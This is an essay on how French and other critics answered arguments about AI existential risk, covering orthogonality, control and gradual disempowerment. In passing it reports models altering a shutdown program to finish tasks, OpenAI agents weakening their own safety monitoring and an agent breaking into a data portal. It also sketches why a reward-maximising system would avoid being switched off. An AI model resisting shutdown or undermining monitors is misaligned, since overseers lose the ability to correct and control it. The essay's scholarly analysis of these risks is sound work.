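Ganascia misreads Bostrom on the will, because Bostrom's argument doesn't require a machine with a will of its own. In his example of the giant calculator, the superintelligence stays subject to the objective somebody gave it, and the danger comes from its pursuit of that objective. Ganascia also assumes that people can assign objectives reliably, which is the premise in dispute. Even if the OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring were still working on their assigned tasks, that would hardly reassure anyone.

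Part of the difficulty was that Ganascia was answering several people at once. His 2018 article groups Hawking, Musk and Kurzweil with everyone who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the range of human abilities. In an interview for Visionary Marketing's *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?* (2024), he gave his interviewer the impression that the singularity and AGI are different things. The two are different, and if French critics had made the distinction in 2017, they would have had to answer Bostrom separately.

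### The arsonist fireman

Ganascia describes an arsonist fireman (*pompier pyromane*), who raises the alarm about a fire he is helping to light. Elon Musk fits the description, since he warned of the dangers of AI in 2014 and helped to found OpenAI the next year. Leroux and Larivée list the motives Ganascia suggested: a taste for excess, free publicity, and political gains for the big technology companies. They add that these companies lose nothing by raising the alarm, because if the singularity never comes, people will be relieved, as they were when the year 2000 computer bug did little harm.

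The comparison with the millennium bug weakens their argument. Programmers had spent years correcting the dates in old software before the end of 1999, so the lack of serious failures that night does not show that the alarm was false. Jonas's defence of the alarmist applies here too.

The image of the arsonist fireman also fits some of the people who gave warnings much better than others. Hawking had no AI to sell, and Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford. Yudkowsky set out to build a superintelligence and changed his mind, which is the reverse of what an arsonist fireman does. Even where the image fits, it is a reason to check the warning with somebody else, and the warning might still be true. Critics have made this charge against the industry much more often since 2023, when the companies' directors began to sign warnings.

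### Gnosis and the serpent of Genesis

Ganascia called the singularity a modern gnosis. The gnostics, religious groups of the first Christian centuries, believed that a lesser and perhaps wicked power had made the material world. They hoped that secret knowledge would free the spirit from the body. Ganascia saw the same pattern in people who find the human body badly designed, expect to leave it by uploading their minds, and look forward to a moment that will divide history in two. He also drew a parallel, which Ben-Ari found striking, with monotheism and its promise of a better world.

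Olivier Rey, a French mathematician turned philosopher, developed the comparison in his 2018 book, *Leurre et malheur du transhumanisme*, and in a talk at a Jewish study day on Genesis. In *Le serpenteau transhumaniste*, Rey (2020) begins by saying that transhumanism's grandest promises, such as immortality and uploading, are not serious. He traces these promises to the reversal of a metaphor. Journalists called the first computers electronic brains, and engineers later began to describe the brain as a computer made of meat, and therefore as something they could connect and upgrade.

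Rey argues that companies pay for such ideas because a project can be useful to business even if it never succeeds. People used to accept the strain of constant change because they believed in progress. Many now doubt that the next innovation will make life better, and Rey thinks companies need larger and larger promises to keep people going.

Rey compares these promises with the serpent's in Genesis. God lets Adam and Eve eat from every tree but one. Rey reads this ban as a gift, because it teaches them that their power includes the power not to do something. The serpent persuades them that a limit is an insult, and that they will be like gods without it. They end up less free, and Rey expects the same of people who "augment" themselves. His example is a project by Google's health subsidiary to follow 10,000 volunteers for at least four years with sensors on their wrists. He adds that people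 who depended on implants could hardly rebel, since whoever ran the system could switch the implants off.

Rey ends with a joke from his school playground, in which the answer to "What is small, yellow and very frightening?" is "A chick with a machine gun." He means that people have acquired enormous power but kept the wishes of infants. Bostrom similarly compared humanity facing an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb. Both images are close to Anders's Promethean gap, but the two men disagree about what growing up would mean. Rey wants people to accept limits for their own sake, while Bostrom hopes that they will solve the control problem and then go on to something better. Because this disagreement is about values, a working method of alignment would not settle it.

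### The chimpanzees of Grenoble

Pièces et main d'œuvre had attacked transhumanism for years before Ganascia's book, as part of their campaign against the nanotechnology centre in Grenoble. They call themselves "chimpanzees of the future", a phrase from the British engineer Kevin Warwick, who predicted that people who refused to improve themselves would become a subspecies with roughly the status of chimpanzees.

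*Écrasons l'infâme*, by Pièces et main d'œuvre, argues that religious believers will not stop transhumanism. Its title comes from Voltaire's battle cry against the Church. The group recalls a meeting on nanotechnology at which the bishop of Grenoble listened and raised no objection. After the bishop left, a researcher told his colleagues how afraid he had been that the bishop would say something. At another meeting, a Jesuit physicist said that salvation was open to all souls, including those uploaded to the internet. The group thinks a new religion is replacing the old ones, a cult of the "Mother Machine" that grows out of an infant's wish to merge with everything around it.

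The Grenoble critics reject attempts at balance. In one of their comparisons, monkeys complain that industrialists are destroying the forest, and a mediator proposes that the monkeys give up part of it and keep a reserve. Each later dispute ends in the same kind of compromise, until no monkeys are left. Bostrom makes a similar point about apes, that the survival of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. The stronger party in his argument would be a machine, whereas for the Grenoble critics it is engineers and their employers, who are already here.

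This is why the group could never be allies of Ganascia, although he rejected the singularity as firmly as they did. He wanted people to use AI while watching over their privacy, whereas the group wanted the laboratories closed. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Le Jean-Gabriel illustré*, an anonymous satire on their site, puns on his surname and *ganache*, French for an old fool. Its author calls him a media technocrat whose ethics committees supply "accompanying criticism", meaning criticism that accompanies a technology but never stops it. The author also admits to having ordered Ganascia's books but not yet read them. Still, the charge has some substance, because a critic who tells the public that the machines will always keep to their objectives gives people one less reason to ask whether anyone should build them.

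### Whether a religious shape makes a claim false

In 1931 a Belgian priest, Georges Lemaître, proposed that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the idea partly because it looked so much like the Creation. In the 1960s, measurements of radiation left over from the early universe showed that the idea was broadly right. Its resemblance to the Creation had given the physicists a reason to be careful, but it was not evidence about the age of the universe.

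Good anticipated the complaint that AGI comes out of science fiction. *Ultraintelligent Machines* quotes his 1965 remark that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". Kyrou (2018) suggests that AI research may be inseparable from Frankenstein and the Terminator. If so, the sober parts of the field originate in science fiction as much as the wild ones do.

The religious form of a belief can reveal something about the people who hold it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes how Kurzweil keeps fifty boxes of his dead father's letters, music and bills, in the hope that an AI will one day use them to recreate his father. Few people with such a hope could judge the evidence impartially, so others have good reason to discount Kurzweil's claim that the technology will arrive within his own lifetime. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, also discusses this dream of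 a paradise made by machines, again naming Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

Warnings of extinction satisfy different wishes, if any. Some people may enjoy being among the few who understand the danger. But a millenarian expects an event that God has fixed in advance and that will save the faithful, whereas Bostrom describes one that people might prevent and that would save nobody, and he doesn't promise believers an escape from the body.

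French critics still had some reason to group Bostrom with Kurzweil. Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his ideal of technological maturity could easily include a paradise. The comparison with religion fits those hopes, but it does not refute the five premises of the existential risk argument, because someone could believe all five and want nothing more from the future than an ordinary lifespan.

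### The restatement of 2025

Leroux and Larivée try to strengthen Ganascia's case with three classic accounts of science. One is Thomas Kuhn's, in which scientists replace one framework, or paradigm, with another when unsolved puzzles pile up. Leroux and Larivée argue that machines able to answer everything would end this process, and that believers in the singularity have therefore abandoned science as Kuhn described it. But a machine can be a better scientist than any human without knowing everything, and its scientific revolutions might just happen more often.

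Karl Popper required a scientific theory to be open to refutation. The two authors complain that there are too many versions of the singularity, with too many dates, for any observation to count against it. Yet one of the dates they mention, 2023, which they attribute to the writer Vernor Vinge, has passed without a singularity, so that forecast was refutable and has been refuted. Popper's test is harder to apply to Bostrom's argument, because waiting for the decisive observation would mean risking the catastrophe he warns about. Researchers can still test his premises one at a time, for instance by checking whether AI agents resist correction when it interferes with a task.

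They take from the sociologist Robert Merton the norm that scientists should put knowledge before personal gain. Their appeal to this norm repeats the arsonist fireman argument and has the same limits. They also write that promoters of the singularity rarely mention nuclear war. This is untrue of Bostrom, who listed nuclear war beside superintelligence in 2002.

Leroux and Larivée's boldest claim is that AI only processes what people already know and cannot produce anything beyond its data. They cite Ganascia for the first part, although in 2018 he had written that computers were helping to prove theorems and constructing knowledge from masses of data. By the time their article went online in February 2026, AI had already helped to produce new results. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind used a language model to write programs that built large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid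 with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, the programs found a larger set than mathematicians had. Leroux and Larivée's statement that today's AI cannot generalise outside its own field is also outdated, as is Ellul's argument about narrow machines. Their example of a self-driving car that is helpless with a flat tyre holds up better.

To show how limited neural networks are, they quote the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who said in 2019 that a two-year-old child easily outdoes such networks. Bengio has since become alarmed about AI. Ill Will's *End of Technics* mentions that he signed the open letter of March 2023 asking for a six-month halt to the development of more powerful systems.

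The restatement therefore fixes none of the weak points, but it does raise a worry that doesn't depend on the singularity. Leroux and Larivée fear that people who hand their problems to machines will lose the ability to reason, a theme Éric Sadin had already raised in his 2018 book on AI. They cite tests of English schoolchildren, in which the share who had mastered proportions fell from about 20 per cent in 1976 to under 5 per cent in 2006. If the figures are right, the teaching or testing of mathematics had gone badly wrong by 2006, sixteen years before ChatGPT was released.

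## 2023 to 2026: the answer that a machine has no mind

Until 2022, French critics of the singularity mostly answered books. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, they had a two-page open letter to answer, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with catastrophic risks. The institute asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. By early May more than 27,000 people had signed the letter, including Elon Musk, Nate Soares and two researchers at the Sorbonne, Raja Chatila and Laurence Devillers.

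The signatories asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over all jobs and put control of civilisation at risk. They also asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Elsewhere they wrote of "digital minds" that nobody, including their makers, can reliably control. This wording gave critics the obvious reply that a computer program has no mind, so a warning about digital minds seems to be about something that does not exist.

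### A badly posed problem

The philosopher Anne Alombert doesn't go that far. In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, an essay published in the online review La Vie des idées in February 2025, she begins by arguing that phrases such as "machine learning" and "conversational agent" credit devices with abilities that people used to attribute only to persons. She puts the letter's digital minds in the same mythology as Kurzweil's singularity, much as Ganascia had grouped Bostrom with Kurzweil in 2017.

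Her main authority is Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher who thought his contemporaries misunderstood machines. The teaching handout *Extraits Simondon 2 pour cours technique* (2024) reprints the passage she relies on, from his 1958 book on technical objects. Simondon wanted to show that the robot does not exist. He wrote that an educated man would never talk about the figures in a painting as though they had an inner life and a good or bad will, yet talks about machines that threaten humanity as though they had souls and intentions of their own. Simondon called this a mythical picture of the robot.

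Alombert also draws on Georges Canguilhem, the philosopher and historian of science who supervised Simondon's thesis on technical objects. In a Sorbonne lecture, *The brain and thought* (1980), Canguilhem objected to expressions such as "conscious machine", "artificial brain" and "artificial intelligence". He accepted the computer as a scientific model for studying the brain, but argued that the model had since become an advertising slogan and then propaganda. Its purpose, in words Alombert quotes, was to "conceal the presence of decision-makers behind the anonymity of the machine".

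Alombert concludes that the problem is badly posed (*mal posé*), but stresses that neither man's view implies that digital technology is safe. She sees a new industrial revolution that automates writing and other mental work, not the arrival of a digital mind. She thinks people should therefore ask what this revolution will do to their own minds and societies, and answers that they may lose some of their faculties.

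Simondon's comparison shows that it is a mistake to attribute a will to a machine, but not that the machine is harmless. Unlike a painted figure, a machine acts on the world. The signatories could have written "systems" instead of "minds" without losing anything important. Alombert's own question is a good one, but it doesn't make theirs badly posed. A doctor can ask both whether a drug is addictive and whether an overdose kills.

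### Calculation without understanding

The philosopher Besnier, the mathematician Besse and the journalist Duquesne published *Intelligence artificielle* in the Catholic daily La Croix in May 2024. They wrote that debates about when machines will overtake people distract the public from less visible dangers, and they wanted the myths of science fiction to stay in the cinema. They thought people were more likely to become like machines, by dealing with them all day, than to be overtaken by them. Someone who has to get past an automated form or telephone menu learns to use only the words it accepts.

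They gave no evidence that worry about one danger reduces worry about the others. One of their own examples, high-speed share trading, shows that people can lose control of a program that has no mind. In August 2012 faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders, and the firm lost about $440 million in the 45 minutes before its staff could stop the program.

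In *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?*, the essayist Nicolas Bonanni (2025) replies to the sociologist Franck Cochoy, who had compared the refusal to recognise AI as intelligent to racism and sexism. Bonanni answers that "intelligence" has at least four meanings: a stock of knowledge, the ability to understand, the ability to act effectively, and the ability to live in an ethical relation with one's surroundings. In his view, computers have only the first and third. He argues that they find correlations in data and can answer "How?" but never "Why?".

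He doesn't expect this to limit them much, and he accepts that future systems will probably enter fields that people now consider strictly human. He worries that people who define intelligence as calculation will come to see themselves as outdated calculators, like Anders's man ashamed beside his machine. He traces the definition to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that reason is nothing but reckoning.

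Bonanni's account fits Bostrom's argument closely, though he does not discuss extinction. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system could know a vast amount and be highly effective without having any ethical relation to its surroundings. Bonanni gives a human example, a society whose pursuit of efficiency, cut off from ethics, has produced enough nuclear weapons to destroy the Earth dozens of times.

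### Yuk Hui and the clockwork computer

The Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui, who has written at length on Simondon, criticises both the people who fear AI and the people who belittle it. In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, Hui (2023) argues that apocalyptic talk about AI repeats a biblical idea that history moves towards a final end. He calls the singularity a myth, and a harmful one when people present it as near. But he also says that linking the singularity to theology does not help anyone understand AI. That criticism applies to much of what Ganascia and Rey wrote.

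Hui's example of a critic who belittles AI is the American philosopher John Searle. In 1980 Searle imagined himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following English rules for matching symbols. People outside would think he understood Chinese, although he didn't know a word of it. He concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either.

Hui objects that Searle was picturing an eighteenth-century automaton. In a mechanical watch, each part pushes the next, and if one gear breaks, the whole watch stops. Since the 1940s, engineers have also built machines that work by feedback, comparing their results with a target and adjusting what they do next. Hui considers this a basic form of reflection, and thinks philosophers have spent too much effort distinguishing humans from machines. He proposes that people suspend their stereotypes of machines instead of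 suspending AI development, and use machines as prostheses that extend what a person can do.

He also asks why people fear AI when few fear that cars or planes will slip out of human control. His own account of feedback suggests an answer. A machine that corrects its course towards a target will go on doing so even if the target is wrong. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, drew this conclusion in 1960, and it did not depend on the machine having a mind. He warned that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

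### A machine that cannot die

In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Heman Shakeri (2026), a data scientist at the University of Virginia, draws as sharp a line between humans and machines as anyone. Shakeri accepts that the engineering works. Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known earlier critic of AI to draw on Heidegger, had doubted that computers would ever beat chess champions, and Shakeri grants that Dreyfus was partly wrong. Shakeri's own argument is about what a machine is, however well it performs.

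Shakeri's argument starts from death. People know they will die, so their time is limited and their choices matter to them. Heidegger called this concerned involvement in one's own life Care (*Sorge*). An AI model does not face death. When one training episode ends, it starts another, so it has "infinite lives" and nothing at stake. Shakeri infers that the model can never feel the unease that makes a person stop and ask whether to do a task at all. A manager who uses software to schedule her staff may sense that something is deeply wrong even while the figures improve, but the software has no such sense.

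Shakeri concludes from this that the pursuit of AGI confuses calculation with Care, and that the alignment problem is a pseudo-problem, because nobody needs to make a calculator care about human values. Shakeri also argues that people cannot measure all their values on one scale, so anyone who turns values into targets has misunderstood them. In Shakeri's view, engineers should treat AI as equipment, like a hammer, and calibrate it to serve the particular person who is responsible for its use. Irreversible decisions should stay with people, who can suffer the consequences.

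Shakeri illustrates the lack of Care with a medical program that saves money by refusing expensive patients, a police program that keeps sending officers to districts they already patrol heavily, and a recommendation program that spreads outrage because it attracts clicks. Alignment researchers use similar examples to show that their problem is real. If a system can never question its objective, its makers have to get the objective right, which is the alignment problem. Calibrating an instrument to serve someone reliably is the same problem. Shakeri also states that the lack of Care does not replace the technical causes of such failures, but then it can't be a reason to think that a worse failure won't happen.

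The mathematics of training gives the argument less support than Shakeri thinks. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, engineers usually multiply a reward by a factor γ (gamma), slightly less than 1, for every step of delay. Shakeri points out that they do this to keep an endless sum finite, not to represent mortality. But the same sum also describes a system that has a fixed chance, 1 − γ, of ending at each step. If γ is 0.99 and the system earns 1 at every step, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 100. If somebody switches the system off after ten steps, the total is about 9.6. A system that maximised this total would avoid being switched off, without any fear of death. Real AI models may not maximise anything so neatly, but the example shows that a system can resist being switched off without having Care.

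Shakeri is more convincing about how companies teach chatbots to behave. Paid raters judge the answers, and training pushes the model towards what they prefer overall. Shakeri compares this with a standard result in statistics. If half of a group want bluntness at level 2 on a ten-point scale and half want level 8, a model that minimises squared error will predict 5, which nobody wants. Preference training uses a different formula, but it also merges many people's judgements into one score. Engineers have methods for handling divided groups, as Shakeri admits, but somebody still has to decide whose preferences count, however good the calculation is.

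### From no mind to no danger

Searle made the inference from "no mind" to "no danger" explicit in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He argued that people need to fear a malicious machine only if its malice is real, and that real malice requires consciousness. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes passages from the book in which Bostrom had already set the matter aside, taking no position on whether a superintelligence would have conscious experience. Bostrom also wrote that the question of "true intentionality", whether a machine's states are really about anything, "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book".

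A critic can answer that the premises still mention goals, and that only a mind can have a goal. But the premises require goals only in the thin sense in which the chess program Stockfish has the goal of defending its pieces.

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, think that present systems have nothing like desires, and that the categories they use may match no human concept. A machine with a less human mind may therefore be harder to align. For example, a machine with no concept of injury could not follow Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Cappelen and Dever hope that people could find a concept in the machine that serves a similar purpose, but looking for it would be extra work for alignment researchers.

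"Mind" can also mean competence, such as the ability to grasp a situation, reason about causes and plan. A machine without a mind in this sense would be less dangerous, but that is a prediction about performance, and it is now largely out of date. When a coding agent repairs a program, it changes one line, runs the program again and checks whether the fault has gone. People often find causes the same way. Bonanni could reply that this isn't real understanding, but if the lack of understanding doesn't limit what the agent can do, it doesn't reduce the danger.

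Tests in 2025 and incidents with OpenAI's agents in 2026 showed that an AI system can get round human controls whether or not it feels anything, though they didn't show that extinction is likely. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research gave several models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Some altered the shutdown program and carried on. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the behaviour disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. The models probably had no wish to survive and were just finishing the task, as one would expect from the thesis of instrumental convergence.

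### Two senses of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven in the Netherlands, have a better objection, which is about logic and does not depend on consciousness. They reduce the existential risk argument to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true, but only because "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities and more, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has. This change of meaning makes the argument invalid, so they try to give the word a single meaning throughout.

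If both premises are about general intelligence, it is not obvious that a system could keep just any goal. People can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could later ask whether it was worth doing and stop. A system that exceeded people at virtually every mental task should be able to do the same.

Suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, plays better than any human and threatens nobody, because it considers only moves on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the game and work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could work this out couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Any line between the thoughts it can and can't have seems arbitrary.

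Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that might repair the argument. The first is that no goal is really better than any other, so there is nothing to discover by reflection. The second is that a machine could know what is right and have no motive to do it. They reply that anyone who relies on either assumption has to defend it. They also allow that instrumental AI might still cause a catastrophe and that they may have made a mistake. In a post titled *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, Cannon asked readers of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, to look for a mistake.

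The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who later signed the open letter, replied within months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but doubts that it would often change them. A machine that makes paperclips might consider preserving ecosystems instead, but it could compare the two goals only by the standard of its present one. It would choose whichever led to more paperclips, and so would usually keep the goal it had. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a stronger machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first one changes its goal, and offers it a mountain of paperclips if it does.

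He also answers the complaint about arbitrary lines. He argues that a superintelligence could consider the statement that killing everyone has negative utility, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. If "utility" meant games of Go won, it would reject both claims as false, because an intelligent system avoids false conclusions as well as reaching true ones.

Müller and Cannon could reply that some things are wrong whatever a machine's goal is. Häggström accepts that this would rescue their case, but only if three disputed theses were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and knowing them makes it act on them. If each thesis had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be one in eight. Even if all three were true, people might not be safe. Bostrom considered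 the possibility that morality requires as much pleasure as possible, in which case a perfectly moral machine might replace human brains with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström's reply assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what is in dispute, and he partly admits this weakness. Present systems don't seem to have a single goal like the paperclip machine's. Training leaves them with many tendencies, some of which conflict. But present systems don't support the hope that moral thoughts will keep a machine in check either. Any leading chatbot can now discuss every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, including the thought that some things are more important than winning. The OpenAI agent weakened safety monitoring even though it could presumably have explained why an agent shouldn't do that.

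Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with a suggestion that fits such systems better. A machine's goals may change over time until they settle, like a ball rolling across uneven ground. They can settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the three moral theses are right. They may also have a limited number of places to settle, some much better for people than others. Alignment would then mean starting the machine on a slope that leads to a good one.

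This makes Müller and Cannon's objection useful to the people they criticise. If a capable system can revise its goals, giving it good ones isn't enough, because it might reason its way out of them. Müller and Cannon found a real gap in the simple version of the argument, but the ability to revise its goals doesn't necessarily make a machine safer.

### The people behind the machine

Canguilhem's remark about hidden decision-makers still holds, because it doesn't depend on what machines can do. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight. The airline refused to pay. It argued in effect to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate him.

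Reports of rogue agents can have the same effect. When an agent breaks into a data portal, somebody has chosen how much access to give it and somebody has decided that it passed enough tests. A headline with the agent as its subject leaves these people out. Writers on alignment study in detail what a model does under pressure, but they often say less about who put it in that position. The signatories of the open letter only partly shared this blind spot. They wrote about digital minds, but they also addressed the laboratories directly and insisted that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions.

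People can also use the word "tool" to avoid responsibility. Under Shakeri's rule, the person who uses the instrument answers for it. If a company gives one employee forty agents to supervise, she will approve most of their work without reading it. When something goes wrong, she will take the blame instead of the managers who chose that number.

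## 2023 to 2026: Ellul's readers answer that control is already lost

An employee who approves the work of forty AI agents without reading it has lost control of that work, even though no machine has rebelled. Several of Ellul's readers think most of society was in a similar position long before AI agents existed. In 2023 Heystee, of Memorial University in Newfoundland, used this idea to answer Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that had published an overview of catastrophic AI risks that June.

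### "Rogue" and "out of control"

Heystee calls a technology out of control if it works against human interests or purposes and people have no obvious way to bring it back into line. To be rogue, it must also oppose people openly, so that they notice it frustrating their aims. The society Ellul described is out of control but not rogue, because it trains its members to cooperate. Accountants, doctors and factory workers learn to work as efficiently as possible, and most do so willingly because efficiency seems to give them more means of getting whatever they want. People who choose an inefficient life end up at the margins, where they don't hinder anyone else.

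Heystee thinks Bostrom and the Center make three mistakes. First, they expect the danger to come from one identifiable machine. Bostrom discusses physically confining a superintelligence, but Heystee sees the danger in a drive for efficiency that runs through every office and school, so there is no single place to confine it. Second, they assume that people can still steer AI towards its benefits and away from its dangers. Heystee argues that each technique grows out of problems left by earlier ones, and that nobody could have used the risks of nuclear power or the bomb to hold them back indefinitely. Third, they place the loss of control in the future, which implies that people are in control now.

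Heystee calls the case for the danger of superintelligence reasonable and defers to technical experts on how likely that danger is. But Heystee objects that warnings about the future may convince people that they control their machines for now.

The first charge fits Bostrom's 2014 book better than it fits the Center, whose overview includes a long passage on competitive pressure that Heystee cites in support of Ellul. The third charge is also out of date. Heystee could write in 2023 that no particular machine had yet defied people in a significant way. Since then, models have altered a shutdown program in tests, and OpenAI's agents have weakened the company's safety monitoring, so both kinds of lost control can now be present at once.

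A more basic difficulty with the definition is that "working against human interests" is different from "going where nobody chose to go". About a fifth of the world's children died before the age of five in 1950, and fewer than one in twenty-five do now. Nobody steered all the techniques behind this change, from vaccines to sewers to fertiliser, but few parents would say the change went against their interests. Heystee's argument gives much stronger support to the claim that nobody chose the general direction of technical development than to the claim that the direction is bad.

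### A frightening story and an acceptable present

In *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, Azaïs (2025) also starts from Ellul. Much like Besnier and colleagues in La Croix, Azaïs argues that AI makes people behave like machines more than it replaces them with machines. A program can sort people only after someone has described them in a form it can process. The institution that uses the program then adapts to its categories, and people adapt to the institution. Azaïs gives the example of trading algorithms, which help produce the market movements they are supposed to predict.

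For Azaïs, the singularity is an allegory of the present. People already depend on a technical system they can't direct, but the story moves that dependence into the future and turns the system into an almost supernatural being. Azaïs quotes Ellul's remark that people who have seen monstrous machines in science fiction find real technology reassuring by comparison. On this view, stories about killer AI could make a clerk less troubled that her employer counts her keystrokes.

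That is possible, but Azaïs offers no evidence that it happens. Someone who fears superintelligence could just as easily become more suspicious of the software at work. Azaïs also treats the open letter of 2023 as a revival of the idea of the singularity, and ties the singularity to machine consciousness, but the existential risk argument doesn't require machines to be conscious.

Azaïs then calls alignment a contradiction, because people want tools so powerful and independent that they no longer understand them, but also want to control those tools with rules. But something can be independent and still serve people, as a guide dog does when it makes its own decisions in traffic and takes its owner where she wants to go. Making such dogs reliable took thousands of years of breeding and still takes months of training, and nobody yet knows how to do the same for a superintelligence. Azaïs describes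 the problem that alignment researchers start from. It may be unsolvable, but the essay does not show that it is.

The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, an Orthodox Christian, takes superintelligence more literally. Cheaney reports in *The unmaking of humanity* that Kingsnorth's book *Against the Machine* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky on a superintelligence that gives itself a body made from DNA, after which everyone dies. In an interview with Sayers (2025), *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?*, Kingsnorth said that destroying data centres would be a good idea if they were developing superhuman AI, but that someone would rebuild them unless people had changed how they see the world. He admires the Luddites, who could find the machines that threatened them, but he said the digital system has no central computer that anyone could hit with a pickaxe.

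Kingsnorth therefore shares Bostrom's fear and Ellul's diagnosis, but it is hard to tell what he means by "the Machine". *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'*, a review in The New Atlantis, collects his descriptions of it, which include an impulse, a new god, capitalism, the city and a tendency as old as the Egyptians. The review calls some of his larger claims "too vague to call either correct or incorrect". If the Machine includes both the pyramids and QR-code menus in cafés, calling superintelligence its latest form doesn't help anyone decide what to do about superintelligence.

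### Losing control without a rogue agent

Before Heystee, some alignment researchers had described a similar loss of control that did not require a single machine to seize power. In 2019 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, worried that people would become extremely good at pursuing whatever they could measure and would gradually lose control of everything else. In 2021 Andrew Critch imagined automated companies that supplied one another and slowly stopped serving human needs.

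In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed these worries into a general theory. They think economies, states and cultures currently serve human wants fairly well because people influence them deliberately, by voting, buying and protesting, and, less obviously, because none of them can run without human work. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay because somebody needs her work too. If AI systems did all this work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence would weaken.

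In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 in wages. If AI raises output to 1,000 while wages stay at 60, workers can still buy what they bought before, but their pay has fallen from 60 per cent of the economy to 6, and businesses have much less reason to care what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute disempowerment if the owners of AI systems then bid up the price of land and energy, so that the same 60 units buy less food and heating. At the extreme, people could not survive.

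Governments face similar changes. Rulers who need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers have to keep some of their goodwill, and police officers can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Kulveit and colleagues fear that taxes on AI companies could put every government in that position. An obvious remedy is to use those taxes to pay everyone a state income, but that would make people dependent on a state that no longer needed their taxes or labour.

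Culture also loses a safeguard. Beliefs that ruin the people who hold them have usually died out with those people, but AI systems could keep spreading them.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" catastrophe, a sudden event caused by a very powerful AI, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock makes it collapse permanently. For example, a country might have voters who no longer trust any recording, hospitals that hackers have attacked twice and a government that nobody believes. A long power cut that the country would once have survived could then cause it to collapse.

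Kasirzadeh hopes that this view can reconcile two groups of researchers. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn about AI, said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a leading figure in AI ethics, were not "existentially serious". In Kasirzadeh's account, the harms that Gebru studies could be the early stages of the catastrophe that Hinton fears.

*Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, and that nobody has a plausible plan for what else is needed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual loss of control as a risk that nobody intends and no single agent causes. Much of the remedy it proposes lies outside the laboratory, in how societies adopt AI and provide for people who lose their work.

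### What human work is for

These theories have a good deal in common with Ellul's, but they disagree about where control lies today.

| | Ellul and Heystee | Kulveit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the process | The search for the most efficient method | Competition to replace people with better and cheaper AI | Harms that build up and reinforce one another |
| When people lose control | They already have | As AI replaces human work and judgement | Gradually, and then for good in a collapse |
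| What human work does | Ties people to the technical system | Makes institutions respond to people | Losing it is one harm among several |
| What happens to human wants | Schooling and work reshape them | Culture shapes them, but they remain the standard | Manipulation can distort them |
| How it may end | An orderly society that nobody directs | People without influence, possibly extinct | Irreversible collapse |
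| Where a remedy starts | People who come to value something besides efficiency | Measuring and protecting human influence | Treating social harms as part of existential risk |

The disagreement about work matters most. Ellul saw the automated factory's need for people who would not strike as a weakness of the system. Kulveit and colleagues treat the same dependence as the main reason institutions serve people at all. If they are right, people have not yet lost control, and AI could remove the safeguard that has protected them through every earlier change. Heystee's view implies that people already had little control left to protect.

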